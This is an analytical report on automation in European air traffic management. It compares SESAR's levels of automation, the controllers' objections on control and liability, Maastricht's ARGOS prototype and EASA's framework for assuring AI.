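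The plan would also change what controllers know. Their licences now tie them to particular airspace, but the Joint Undertaking expects automation to let them work across wider areas, with their competence linked to operating the system "rather than to specific sectors". Yet it says the supervisor has the right to overrule the machine because a controller may have "particular operational understanding" that the machine may lack. Some of that understanding is local, such as knowing where conflicts recur or how storms build up over a mountain range. A controller who covers a much larger area will probably have less of it.

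The SESAR Joint Undertaking also plans for more automation in the cockpit. Its research priorities include single-pilot operations and digital assistants for the flight crew. It describes the task as balancing more automation against society's expectation of a human presence in the cockpit. If automation succeeds both there and on the ground, a ground system may send instructions by data link directly to an aircraft's system, with only one pilot and perhaps no controller able to notice a mistake.

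### How the stance moved between 2020 and 2025

The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the main changes in the 2025 edition include the evolved role of humans and closer alignment with EASA's work on AI.

The 2025 edition removes the old level 5, which had no human operator, but gives level 4 more authority. In 2020, a level 4 machine could start actions for most tasks. Now it makes every decision within its scope, over a narrower range of traffic and conditions. The 2025 edition is also the first to set research priorities for the final phase.

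In the new edition's chart of the path to 2045, the Joint Undertaking also changes its label for the role of people, from "human-centric" in the phase that ends in 2035 to "human–machine teaming" in the phase after it. In the first arrangement, designers build the machine around the controller's work, while in the second that work depends on what the machine can do.

### The safeguards

The SESAR Joint Undertaking attaches safeguards to the roadmap. Controllers and technical staff are to help design the new platforms from the early stages. End users will repeatedly test each system, first alone and then with the others, while researchers monitor how well the users perform. Designers are to make AI interpretable to its operators and avoid overloading them with information. Licensing and system certification will change to suit the new way of working, and training should help staff keep their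 skills and understand AI at the level of an expert user.

Once a system is running, providers would track its short- and long-term performance, especially leading indicators, which worsen before the service does. One example might be a rising number of late corrections to the machine's solutions. Such indicators could be valuable at level 4, where no controller watches closely enough to notice a slight problem. But the roadmap contains no threshold at which a provider would have to return to a lower level, so a worsening indicator may lead only to further study.

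Interpretability also helps less as the level of automation rises. At level 2, a controller can use an explanation to judge a proposed turn before approving it. At level 4, the machine has already acted, so an explanation is useful mainly when the controller takes over, with little time to read it, or in an investigation afterwards.

The Joint Undertaking promises, in half a sentence, that what the system requires of people will be "commensurate with human capabilities and limitations". This is potentially the strictest safeguard, because keeping to it could delay the timetable. If controllers cannot regain a full picture of the traffic in the time available, the role of safeguarder is too demanding, and level 4 would have to wait or do without a human fallback.

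### What counts as a risk

The plan's risk table has nine entries, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking lists a delay or a missed milestone as the consequence of each. The risks include investors holding back, research running late and EASA's rules not being "sufficiently supportive" of the first providers to adopt the new systems. No entry covers automation that makes wrong decisions, fails during operation or never becomes good enough for level 4.

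The table lists threats to delivering the plan, so hazards in the control room belong in the safety assessment of each system. But the last of those omissions is a threat to delivery. The plan's economic analysis also relies on an assumption about safety. When the Joint Undertaking calculates the benefits, it assumes that accidents to which air traffic management contributes will not increase. If that refers to the number of accidents, and traffic grows by 57%, the rate per flight would have to fall by more than a third.

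One entry, failure "to manage human resources properly", covers staff shortages, missing skills, human factors and the management of change. Its consequence is again delay. The remedy is to plan staffing well and to involve the workforce, through its professional organisations, in development, deployment and training, to "gain social acceptance of the changes". This purpose is narrower than the one in the roadmap, where user feedback is supposed to shape the systems. Controllers who test a function may conclude that it should not be automated, and a process that aims at acceptance has no obvious way to act on that conclusion.

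## The controllers' case: whoever answers for safety must be able to control it

The organisations that represent controllers accept more automation than their reputation suggests. They object to a machine making the decision while a controller remains answerable for it. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) is a worldwide professional body that writes technical policy. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) and Air Traffic Controllers European Unions Coordination (ATCEUC) are trade union bodies. In their 2017 letter to EASA, *RMT. 0624 Remote tower operations*, the two call themselves the only recognised EU social partners for air traffic management staff, a status that gives them a formal place in EU talks between employers and workers. ATCEUC has 34 member unions with more than 14,000 controllers and electronics staff, while the ETF covers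 all of transport.

### What they accept and where they differ

*Automation in the field of Air Traffic Management* (2015), a white paper by Airbus, the controllers' bodies ATCEUC and IFATCA, and the pilots' body ECA, supports advanced automation for many tasks, including managing arrivals at Europe's five busiest airports, detecting conflicts, testing an instruction before sending it, preventing runway incursions and handling routine work such as frequency changes. Its one condition is that human decisions take primacy over the system "independent of the automation level". SESAR level 4 could hardly meet this condition, because controllers cannot overrule a decision they do not know about.

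The unions later accepted more change. The *ATM Social Partners' Joint declaration* (2023), by the unions ATCEUC and ETF and the service providers' association CANSO, describes an "inevitable evolution" towards more digital and automated work. The three organisations agreed to seek a "socially acceptable" response through talks on training, licensing, recruitment and rosters. IFATCA also signed the joint statement in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Transition to a New Service Delivery Model for ATM in Europe*, but that statement supports cloud-based computer systems and does not commit anyone to a level of automation.

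IFATCA has the strictest policy on AI. Its *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) quotes the policy's rule that AI should serve only as decision support and "shall not replace the decision" of the controller. This allows AI at SESAR levels 0 and 1, and arguably at level 2, where the controller approves each solution, but rules it out at levels 3 and 4. The rule does not cover conventional programs, but an older one, which IFATCA (2024) reviewed, does. It requires tools to let controllers "retain complete control of the control task".

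ATCEUC sets no such ceiling, but its concern begins at lower levels of automation. At its meeting in Utrecht, ATCEUC (2025) called for a thorough evaluation of liability wherever air traffic management uses AI, even if only to support decisions. It also asked for legal safeguards and union involvement. The ETF says it is not against technology but wants to limit automation and AI to certain situations. Its statements concentrate on employment. In *Autonomous vehicles need transport workers* (2026), for instance, the federation criticises a European plan for testing driverless vehicles for leaving out social and employment questions.

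### From responsibility to control

Suppose a machine at SESAR level 3 turns an airliner towards another aircraft, and the two lose separation. An investigator asks why the supervising controller did not overrule the turn. The question is fair only if the controller could see the turn in time, recognise that it was wrong and send a better instruction. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, argues in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) that controllers cannot reasonably bear full accountability for errors in opaque automation when they had no influence over its design, testing or limits.

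This principle is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself require controllers to keep control, because a state could satisfy it equally well by making somebody else responsible. IFATCA's policy contains both solutions. One rule keeps the decision with the controller, and another reduces the controller's responsibility in proportion to the level of automation and their ability to intervene. The second rule provides for a situation that the first forbids, at least for AI. IFATCA may be preparing to lose the argument over the first rule, since it predicts in its 2025 paper a "major push" for technology that violates its policies.

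These bodies therefore need a safety argument for keeping control with controllers, and IFATCA offers two. One is that controllers stay good at resolving conflicts by resolving them, so they lose practice when a machine handles the routine cases. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers who want to remove an unreliable human still leave that person the tasks the designers cannot automate. IFATCA calls this the "left-over strategy". The controller receives the hardest traffic at short notice, after a period with little practice and little reason to follow what was happening.

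In a text for SESAR research, the European Commission, a sponsor of the programme, listed stress, inattention, loss of situational awareness and de-skilling among the risks of moving people into a monitoring role. A later section examines experiments on how large these effects are.

IFATCA concedes that some skill loss may do no harm. It compares AI with the arrival of radar in the 1950s and accepts that certain abilities may stop mattering, though it finds it very hard to say which. As a precaution, it wants refresher training at least once a year. If a provider offers too little training and skills decline, IFATCA wants the provider to cut traffic after a system failure to what controllers can still handle. This rule is demanding because the cut would come just when the system had been handling more traffic than people could, so the provider would have to plan for it before the failure.

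The other safety argument is that controllers make up for what designers did not foresee. They improvise when storms close routes, pilots make unusual requests or equipment fails in odd combinations. The International Civil Aviation Organization includes "Creates solutions when no procedure" among the behaviours it expects of a competent controller. On this view, the present system is safe partly because of work that no procedure describes, and designers who study only the procedures will leave that work out of the automated system.

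IFATCA supports this claim mostly with theory and its members' experience. Both are good reasons to take the claim seriously, but neither shows how often improvisation prevents accidents or causes them. The value of improvisation in a thunderstorm is also weak evidence of its value when two predictable flights cross on a quiet night.

If both arguments hold, controllers need to know what the machine is going to do and have time to act on that information, as well as having a formal right to overrule it. IFATCA calls this "human in control". Controllers would set the strategy and take part in resolving conflicts throughout, while the machine supplied predictions, recommendations and explanations. The working group also wants designers to plan for tool failure, with clear operating modes, fallback procedures and displays that let controllers resume a task quickly.

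### The objection to levels

IFATCA's guidance treats the controller, the tools, the procedures and the organisation as one unit, a "joint cognitive human–machine system". The system is called cognitive because people and technology notice, interpret and decide together. The engineers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the underlying idea. IFATCA concludes that a designer should judge how well the whole unit controls the traffic, especially when something unexpected happens, and not how well the machine performs its share.

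The guidance therefore recommends dropping levels and taxonomies of automation altogether. IFATCA mainly objects that they treat tasks as separable, as if a designer could move one from person to machine without changing the others. In the example of the two crossing airliners, a controller who works out the turn also learns where both flights are going and what the crews want. If the machine works it out, the controller has one task fewer but does not learn this, so the next conflict involving either flight is harder to judge. Levels of automation describe who chose the turn but not this effect on the controller's later decisions.

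IFATCA also objects that the scales lead towards a system without an operator, which was truer of SESAR's earlier scales than of the current one. The SESAR Joint Undertaking now shares IFATCA's language of "joint and distributed cognitive systems", but it expects humans to become "system components" in them, whereas IFATCA wants the human to stay in control of the system. Marc Baumgartner, who coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, complains that successive Master Plans since 2012 have left the controller's role ambiguous. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, he writes that controllers face changes nearly every week and are sceptical partly because new tools have seldom worked as promised.

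The joint view is a good way to design and test equipment, because it would make an evaluator measure what happens when a shift changes or a tool fails, as well as how many conflicts the software solves. It is less convincing as a replacement for levels. A regulator, an employer and a court all need to know whether an instruction can reach an aircraft without a person's consent. IFATCA needs to know this too, because its rule that AI may only support decisions sets a limit on a scale of automation, and its rule on responsibility refers to "the level of automation".

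IFATCA also overreaches in the guidance when it writes that automation can exist only where someone fully controls the context or the inputs, which is impossible in aviation. Taken literally, that would rule out TCAS, which works in traffic nobody fully controls. A more modest claim is that a machine deserves trust only in conditions its designers understand. SESAR's predefined scope is meant to ensure this, so the disagreement is about whether designers can set the limits of that scope well and whether the machine can detect them in time.

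### Who would be liable

According to Contissa (2011), in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, liability now falls mainly on controllers and pilots. If the wrong turn in the earlier level 3 example injured passengers, a negligence claim would require them to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, perhaps a controller who had time to notice the turn. The controller's employer may have to pay for that mistake under vicarious liability. In a claim for a defective product, the passengers would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

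A product can be defective because of how it presents correct information. Contissa described an American case about an approach chart for Las Vegas airport. Its data were correct, but the trial judge found the chart defective because its graphics departed radically from the publisher's other charts. By analogy, a conflict display might be defective if it led a careful controller to misread accurate data. Contissa also warned that strict liability might not apply to software supplied as a service, the form that SESAR's new architecture favours. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 narrows this gap by counting software as a product.

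The Maastricht centre has had these questions examined for ARGOS, its prototype that would separate simple traffic itself and help controllers with the rest. The analysts used a method from ALIAS, a SESAR project on liability by the European University Institute and the consultancy Deep Blue, which also assisted at Maastricht. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, the centre's head of ATM development, reports that liability would shift from operators to organisations and producers, and its grounds from negligence to defectiveness. Hendrickx does not explain the reasoning. The finding is against the centre's financial interest, since the centre might have to pay, but it may also reassure controllers whose cooperation the project needs.

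For traffic that ARGOS would handle alone, the finding largely answers the controllers' case, because a controller who took no part in a decision would no longer be the obvious person to sue. Simoncini and Contissa (2017), in *Against the Failures of Risk Regulation*, add a reason to welcome the change: liability encourages prevention and can place the cost of accidents on those best able to spread it. A manufacturer can correct a fault in every centre that uses its software, which no individual controller can do.

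The finding helps much less where the controller still approves solutions. IFATCA's policy is that a controller is not responsible if an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation. But IFATCA assumes that a controller who ignores advice they think is wrong would "most certainly" bear the liability if the aircraft then came too close. If that is right, a controller who doubts the system's solution has a legal reason to accept it, and the human check is weakest in the cases it is meant for.

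A producer could add to this pressure by writing a manual that requires controllers to check every solution. Contissa notes that a user who operates software improperly may share the blame or take all of it. The manual would therefore give the producer a defence, whether or not controllers could do the checking at busy times. This puts the controllers' two aims in conflict, because keeping a firmer hold on the final say makes it harder for them to pass on the liability.

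Controllers also fear standing trial, not only having to pay compensation. After the collision over southern Germany in 2002, a Swiss court convicted three managers and one other employee of the service provider Skyguide and acquitted four of their colleagues. The court found that those convicted could have remedied known safety deficiencies but failed to do so. The ruling is consistent with the controllers' own principle that people should answer for what they could have changed. It also shows that responsibility can move up an organisation without automation, and that individuals may still stand trial when it does.

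Controllers therefore also rely on "just culture", the practice of not punishing people for honest mistakes, so that they report them, while still punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. IFATCA wants to redefine these terms for work with AI. It says controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until the liability question is settled. Even with a clear rule on liability, IFATCA expects controllers to feel responsible for an accident in their airspace, whomever the court blames.

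In the ARGOS analysis, liability would move to organisations and producers because their machine would make the decisions. This eases the worry that controllers would be held liable, but confirms the worry that they would lose control, which IFATCA opposes.

### Jobs, staffing and what anyone can test

One could object that these organisations have jobs to protect. IFATCA lists possible job losses among the effects of automation. ETF titled its 2025 paper *Rising Traffic Demands Binding Safety Targets and Urgent Investment in ATM Staff*. ATCEUC (2026) wants EU policy to raise the unit rates on which airlines' charges depend, and calls inadequate staffing "not an option". It also defends the right to strike, which would give controllers less leverage if machines could keep traffic moving without them.

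The unions do have an interest at stake, but it does not fully explain their case. In the same communiqué, ATCEUC asks for urgent investment in new systems as well as in people. The other parties have interests too, since manufacturers sell automation and providers pay salaries. The unions' complaint about consultation is also specific enough to check. According to minutes from the European Commission (2023), the ETF and ATCEUC said they could not take part properly in SESAR projects because the contracts with professional staff organisations had not been renewed.

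Even people who distrust the controllers' motives can test several of their safety claims. Researchers can put wrong solutions into a simulation and count how many the controllers catch before the instructions take effect. They can switch off a tool after months of use and compare its users with colleagues who never had it. If the users do as well as those colleagues at the same traffic levels, the fear of skill loss is exaggerated for that tool. Researchers can also measure workload, and IFATCA says it would accept an increase only in exchange for a tangible gain in safety and resilience.

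The claim about improvisation is harder to test, because providers record incidents more reliably than they record cases in which a controller prevented one. A trial could run the machine in the background on real traffic, without sending its instructions, and examine each case in which the controller acted differently. In some cases the controller would have prevented an incident, in others only followed a habit, and in others made a mistake that the machine would have avoided. Such a trial could not settle who should answer for a death, or whether a society should let a machine make these decisions.

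## The Maastricht case: automate simple traffic fully and avoid the passive monitor

The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre shares the controllers' worry that people who only monitor a machine lose awareness of the traffic, but it disagrees with IFATCA's conclusion that controllers should take part in resolving conflicts throughout. The centre wants to fully automate the control of its simplest flights, so that controllers can work on the difficult ones and nobody has to only monitor the machine. Its prototype for this is ARGOS, the ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System.

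### Two paths to full automation

The strategy began with an internal study in 2017. According to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a presentation by the centre's staff, the study found that Maastricht had been developing individual products without a systematic plan for automation, and that each advance brought new problems. The presentation describes as a possible myth the common assumption that automating human tasks one by one would eventually lead to full automation.

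It divides the path to full automation into three stages. In Stage I, controllers help develop tools that speed up their decisions. In Stage II, the machine makes most decisions and operators monitor it, though its developers have given too little thought to what operators need. In Stage III, the system runs itself, with only a few engineers supervising it.

Path A gradually gives machines more functions in all traffic. EUROCONTROL argues that this makes Stage II inevitable, presumably because a machine will at some point make most of the decisions while still being too unreliable to work unsupervised. Path B, which Maastricht chose, introduces full automation early, but only in a constrained environment that is then widened. The machine has to be good enough to work alone from the start, which is easier if it handles only simple traffic.

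Stage II is only partly "inevitable" on Path A. If the machine improves gradually across all traffic, people will have to monitor it for a period. But developers need not neglect the operators' needs, because they could test from the beginning how well people monitor. Stage II therefore looks so bad partly because its definition includes that neglect.

The centre also uses a comparison with cars, which has similar limits. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) recounts how companies such as Waymo skipped cars that hand control back to a driver and built driverless taxis for limited areas. But a taxi that reaches the limit of its abilities can usually stop at the roadside, while an airliner has to keep flying and somebody has to keep it separated from other aircraft. De Rooij favours the Maastricht approach and developed the research with the centre's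 help, so the dissertation is informed but not an outsider's assessment.

### How ARGOS would handle a flight

Suppose an airliner enters Maastricht's airspace at 35,000 feet and has to leave at the same level. ARGOS first needs a forecast of its path and those of the flights around it. Hendrickx lists models that predict climb and descent rates and speeds for these forecasts, taking into account the aircraft type, airline, departure and destination airports, and temperature.

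The program then looks for a clearance that keeps the traffic free of conflicts, which is an absolute requirement. Beyond that, ARGOS tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, let it climb as early as possible and keep it high as long as possible before descent. It also has to keep flights inside the sector and put them in a suitable order at the exit. Its solutions must be stable, since a plan that changed with every radar update would confuse controllers and send pilots too many messages. Hendrickx's more advanced requirements include avoiding active military areas, solving conflicts among several aircraft together and scoring solutions for safety and efficiency.

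Whether ARGOS may act alone on its plan depends on how the flight is classified. A basic flight, usually an overflight at a constant level, needs little attention from a controller. A non-basic flight may change level several times and come close to several other flights. The share of basic flights largely determines how much ARGOS could do. EUROCONTROL stated in 2019 that 80% of Maastricht's traffic climbs or descends, so ARGOS could take about a fifth of the traffic if only level overflights counted as basic. It could take more if the centre also counted a climb through empty airspace as basic.

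ARGOS would send the clearance to the cockpit by data link. De Rooij reports that nearly all flights above 28,500 feet in European airspace have had to carry data link equipment since 2020. Messages take longer than radio calls, and crews and controllers are not supposed to use them for urgent instructions. If a basic flight needed an urgent turn, a controller would probably have to give the instruction by voice.

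Finally, the ground system checks whether the crew has acted on the message. For a change of level, it compares the cleared level with the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits through its transponder. This can reveal a mistake before the aircraft flies through the wrong level. For a change of route, it compares the clearance with the extended projected profile, the path the aircraft's flight computer has calculated. Hendrickx describes similar checks for new transponder codes and radio frequencies.

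The route check works only for aircraft that send their projected profile. In 2024, about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights set up the necessary connection, according to de Rooij, and the centre expected 800 in 2026, which would be about 15% of the traffic. European rules will require the equipment on newly built aircraft from 2028, but older aircraft will remain in service for many years. Until most flights have the equipment, ARGOS would have to confirm most route changes from the radar track, after the turn has begun, or handle only the flights that have it.

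A correct selection in the cockpit also proves only that the message arrived and the crew accepted it. The clearance itself may still be wrong, so the project envisages a separate automatic monitor to watch ARGOS for malfunctions. Its value would depend on its independence, because a monitor using the same faulty forecast could approve the same faulty clearance.

### Why eight miles are sometimes too few

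ARGOS requires more distance between aircraft the further ahead it looks. In the version Hendrickx presented in 2023, two aircraft must be 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead.

Suppose two airliners at the same level are forecast to pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes. That is legal, because the minimum is 5 miles. But ARGOS requires 8 miles when the pass is eight minutes away, so it treats the pair as a conflict and looks for another solution, such as moving one aircraft 1,000 feet up or down. If nobody acted and the forecast proved right, 7 miles would be enough one minute before the aircraft passed, when ARGOS requires only 6. If the requirement falls evenly between those two points, ARGOS would stop treating the pair as a conflict about four and a half minutes before they passed.

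The extra distance allows for errors in the forecast. An aircraft that flies 22 knots faster than expected will be about 3 miles ahead of its forecast position after eight minutes, which would use up the whole margin if the error brought it directly closer to the other aircraft. The one-mile margin at one minute is larger in proportion, since a speed error would have to reach 60 knots to use it up. It may be meant to cover delays, such as the seconds before a pilot starts to turn.

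In 2019, the requirements were 5, 5.5 and 6.5 miles. Under those values, the two airliners in the example would have passed the test without any instruction. The centre has since doubled both margins, which makes ARGOS more cautious but also more likely to intervene where a controller would wait. In dense traffic, wide margins can rule out every solution. They are much less of a problem on quiet nights, which is one reason to start with them.

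So ARGOS may reject even an 8-mile forecast gap if it forecasts more than eight minutes ahead and the required gap keeps growing. Sideways margins also do little when the system has predicted an aircraft's climb rate wrongly, because the error is vertical. For example, the aircraft may climb too slowly to pass above another flight as planned.

### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning supplies some of the forecasts in ARGOS, but it does not choose the clearance. Carvell and colleagues describe ARGOS's solution methods as heuristics, practical rules written by people, and contrast them with state-of-the-art AI. This division makes approval easier, because engineers can trace a bad clearance to a particular rule and correct it. They cannot trace an error in a learned climb forecast to a rule, but they can compare the forecasts with thousands of real climbs and set margins large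 enough to cover most of the errors.

By October 2019, the centre had run an experiment and trained a model to recognise which flights are basic and why, and EUROCONTROL wanted to train and test it further. Sorting flights is more delicate than forecasting their climb, because a poor classification may mean that no controller looks at a difficult flight, while a poor climb forecast affects one input to a clearance. De Rooij therefore accepts an imperfect early sorting program as long as it errs towards giving easy flights to the controller. De Rooij also expects one fixed set of sorting criteria to be easier to certify than criteria adapted to each controller.

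Hendrickx intends to use the current certification process for ARGOS. That is plausible for written rules and for models trained beforehand and then left unchanged. But Hendrickx also lists models that train while the system is running. These could improve forecasts on a day with unusual winds, but the version in use would no longer be exactly the version tested.

Safety is hard to prove even when the search for clearances uses no machine learning. De Rooij writes that conventional programs for solving conflicts have also stayed out of service because nobody can prove that they are always safe. Path B would require less proof, because the centre would only have to show that ARGOS is safe for basic flights and recognises them correctly.

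### Does Path B avoid the monitor?

The centre plans three modes for ARGOS. They do not match SESAR's levels exactly, but the table shows the closest equivalents.

| ARGOS mode | What ARGOS does | What the controller does | Closest SESAR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and sends approved plans by data link | Approves or rejects each plan, or asks for a new one | 2 |
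| 2 | Plans and controls the flights assigned to it | Controls all other flights and can take back any of ARGOS's | 4 for ARGOS's flights, up to 2 for the rest |
| 3 | Plans and controls all flights, and alerts the controller to any it cannot handle | Monitors when asked, or takes the flight back | 4 |

The second mode is the clearest form of Path B. One sector would operate at two levels at once, with nothing at SESAR level 3, where the controller supervises. SESAR's roadmap, by contrast, moves European air traffic management as a whole up through the levels, including level 3. The two approaches have moved closer together, because the 2025 Master Plan confines level 4 to a predefined scope. But they still differ at the limit of that scope. SESAR's controller goes back to supervising at level 3, the role Maastricht wants to avoid, while in the second ARGOS mode the controller takes the flight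 back and controls it personally.

The case for Path B is fairly strong for a busy daytime sector. Controllers would stay in practice because they would still solve real conflicts. Each flight would have one decision-maker at a time, so controllers would not spend time checking solutions that the machine had already checked. EUROCONTROL admits that controllers would be "barely in the loop" for basic flights, but denies that this forces them to monitor. It argues that, even now, controllers do not follow every aircraft at all times, and that ARGOS will be able to bring them back into the loop when necessary.

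The first claim is true but proves little. Today, a controller who ignores an overflight for five minutes has usually looked at it first and decided that it can wait, whereas with ARGOS the controller may never have looked at it. The second claim depends on the controller learning enough in time. An early version of ARGOS had a window for answering questions such as why a flight was not climbing yet, what climb rate the system had assumed and whether two selected flights were free of conflict. These answers are useful to a controller who has time to ask, but one who has just received an unfamiliar flight in trouble may not know what to ask first.

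Flights handled by ARGOS can also conflict with flights handled by the controller. Suppose ARGOS has the overflight at 35,000 feet and the controller wants to climb another aircraft through that level. The controller and ARGOS then have to settle which aircraft will move. De Rooij calls this a mixed conflict and recommends giving flights that interact to the same party, whether human or machine. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the sorting relies on a forecast that can prove wrong when pilots ask for new levels or storms close routes. A storm could also turn many basic flights into difficult ones at the same time. Under Path B, the controller would then suddenly have to take over several flights without having followed them.

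The problem grows if the centre uses ARGOS to handle more traffic. De Rooij reports that the same number of controllers could work larger or busier sectors. A controller who already has twelve flights may cope with three more from ARGOS, but three more could be too many for a controller with twenty. The centre would therefore have to keep some of the freed capacity in reserve.

Night traffic is the hardest case for the argument. ARGOS began as an idea for a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning, and EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* still gives night traffic as an example of when the system might act alone. At that hour, nearly all flights in a sector may be basic. The controller would then have no difficult traffic to work on, and could only watch the machine or do something else. Watching the machine would amount to Stage II, while doing something else would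 leave nobody ready to take over quickly.

The same thing happens gradually as Path B succeeds. As the constrained environment widens, controllers handle fewer flights, until in the third mode they handle only those that ARGOS cannot. De Rooij suggests keeping a minimum number of flights under human control to prevent boredom and loss of skill. That could work, but the centre would lose part of the benefit of automation, because controllers would handle some flights that the machine could.

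The centre's plans are also less clear about monitoring than its diagram of the two paths. *MUAC CONOPS 2030*, an article by Parys and Hendrickx about the centre's plans for the decade, describes automated systems that control simple flights autonomously but "under full control and supervision of controllers". If controllers supervise each flight, this is SESAR level 3. If supervision only means that they can take a flight back, they will have less control than the phrase suggests. Maastricht would have to choose between these meanings before deciding how many flights a controller may have.

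Path B therefore reduces continuous monitoring in mixed daytime traffic, where controllers have enough work of their own. In exchange, controllers must occasionally take over flights at the boundary. These takeovers may be rarer than lapses of attention under SESAR level 3, but the controller starts with less knowledge of the flight. At night, or once ARGOS handles most of the traffic, Path B has no clear advantage over SESAR's ladder in reducing monitoring.

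### From prototype to control room

The centre has introduced parts of the project step by step, in all kinds of traffic, which is closer to the start of Path A than to Path B. In 2020, it began to colour occupied flight levels in the menus controllers use to enter clearances. In March 2024, it added the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD), which shows controllers the whole range of safe and unsafe actions, not only the conflicts (TU Delft, 2024). According to de Rooij, LORD covers combinations of heading and level for the next eight minutes. The controller still chooses the action, so LORD corresponds to SESAR level 1.

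ARGOS had reached prototype version 2.19 by 2023, but Carvell and colleagues noted that it was still not in operation in January 2026. In 2019, EUROCONTROL sketched how the control room might work on 12 December 2028, with basic and complex traffic handled separately. That date now looks optimistic for anything beyond a limited trial. De Rooij thinks it plausible that certain flights will be highly automated within the coming decade or decades, but does not expect a machine to receive full authority over flights in the short term.

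EUROCONTROL does not appear to have published measurements of how well ARGOS controls traffic. In the closest experiments, including one reported in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), Maastricht controllers shared simulated traffic with a research program simpler than ARGOS. These experiments give some evidence of whether controllers would accept the arrangement, but little of whether ARGOS is safe.

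Hendrickx reports that controllers have been involved from the outset, that automation is open to discussion and that they do not see it as a threat. This is a manager's summary, not a survey. He also says that controllers were bored when traffic collapsed during the pandemic and needed intensive simulator training to stay competent. The centre can cite this as a reason to leave the interesting work to people, but it is equally a warning about what might happen if ARGOS took too much of the traffic.

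We also can't learn much about ARGOS from the centre's recent results. In 2025, Maastricht handled 1.83 million flights with an average delay of 0.28 minutes, slightly better than its target of 0.31. EUROCONTROL (2026) attributes this to sufficient, stable staffing and flexible traffic management, and plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years. *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* (Orban, 2026) reports that delays more than halved in the summer of 2026 while traffic stayed about the same. The centre achieved at least the 2025 result with controllers making the decisions.

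## The regulator's case: no more autonomy than the evidence supports

Maastricht can choose its own path to automation but, like every provider, it has to satisfy its authorities under the safety rules that EASA drafts. In its documents, EASA takes the position that a machine may have as much authority as the applicant can justify, and that the applicant needs more evidence as the possible harm grows. The agency favours neither SESAR's ladder nor Maastricht's separate path.

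### Evidence in proportion to risk

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA writes that the effort spent on assurance should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool that drafts new sector boundaries may need no qualification of its own if engineers verify every draft fully and independently. The tool does need qualification if a provider relies on its drafts in safety-related work without that check.

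Proportionality changes the amount of evidence required but not the standard of safety. EASA holds that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It also accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not, so excessive caution also reduces safety. If a regulator demands too much proof of a good conflict detector, controllers have to keep using a worse one.

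EASA applies similar reasoning to the people in the system. It asks for them to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, a way to override the machine and a way to recover when something goes wrong, because it does not regard a human "in the loop" as enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

That question is difficult for everyone else in the debate. SESAR would have to show that a safeguarder can do the job, and Maastricht would have to show that a controller can take back control of an unfamiliar flight. IFATCA's rule that the controller makes every decision would not be enough by itself if busy controllers approved proposals without judging them.

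### The four building blocks

EASA set out its framework in detail in its March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02. The paper covers only machine learning, and EASA describes its objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance. One worked example is an AI that predicts climb and descent rates, the kind of forecast ARGOS uses. Such an AI can illustrate the framework's four parts, which EASA calls building blocks.

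The first is an analysis of the intended use and its limits. The applicant describes the system's task and users, classifies its AI level, and assesses safety, information security and ethics. They also define the operational domain, which is roughly what SESAR calls the predefined scope. For the climb forecaster, the domain might include certain aircraft types above 24,500 feet. A new aircraft type would then be outside the domain until the applicant showed that the model could handle it.

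The second building block is AI assurance. Engineers usually develop aviation software by breaking requirements down into smaller ones and tracing the code back to them. A model trained on past flights has no line of code that explains why it predicts a slow climb for a full aircraft. EASA therefore also wants evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance.

*Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, quotes EASA on what assurance involves. The data must represent the conditions in which the system will work, and organisations must be able to trace where the data came from. The training and test sets must also be independent of each other, because a model tested on the same flights it was trained on could pass by having memorised them. Assurance also includes explanations for the engineers who develop the model and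 for those who examine its behaviour after an operation.

EASA's third block, human factors, covers the explanations users receive during operations, teaming and the interface, and how people and systems handle errors and failures. For example, a climb forecast might include a range so that the controller can see when it is uncertain. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also list objectives on de-skilling and competency gaps. EASA places these under ethics, and a related objective is for organisations to adapt their training to AI. These objectives address controllers' fear of losing skills, although training may not replace the daily practice that IFATCA wants to preserve.

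The last block, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains, for example because nobody can fully explain the model. The provider might add wider vertical margins or switch to a conventional forecast when the two forecasts differ too much. It might also alert the controller, but this passes the remaining risk to the controller, so the applicant needs evidence that the controller can deal with it.

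### What changes from level 1 to level 3

At AI level 1, the forecaster informs a controller, who decides whether to stop the climb. The evidence mainly concerns how good the forecast is and whether the controller knows how far to trust it.

At level 2, the AI can itself send the instruction to level off, while the controller directs or monitors the AI. A good forecast is no longer enough, because the applicant also has to consider what happens if the controller rejects the instruction, if both act at once, or if the controller notices a mistake only after the pilot has responded. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 slide deck by Soudain, the head of EASA's AI programme, therefore adds human–AI teaming to the framework at this level.

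Level 3A adds a new subject, supervision by a person who may intervene only after an alert. The AI has to recognise the edge of its operational domain early enough for the controller to take over. At level 3B, nobody can take over, so Soudain lists a separate subject, the mitigation of risk in unsupervised automation. Unlike a driverless taxi, such software cannot make the traffic safe by stopping.

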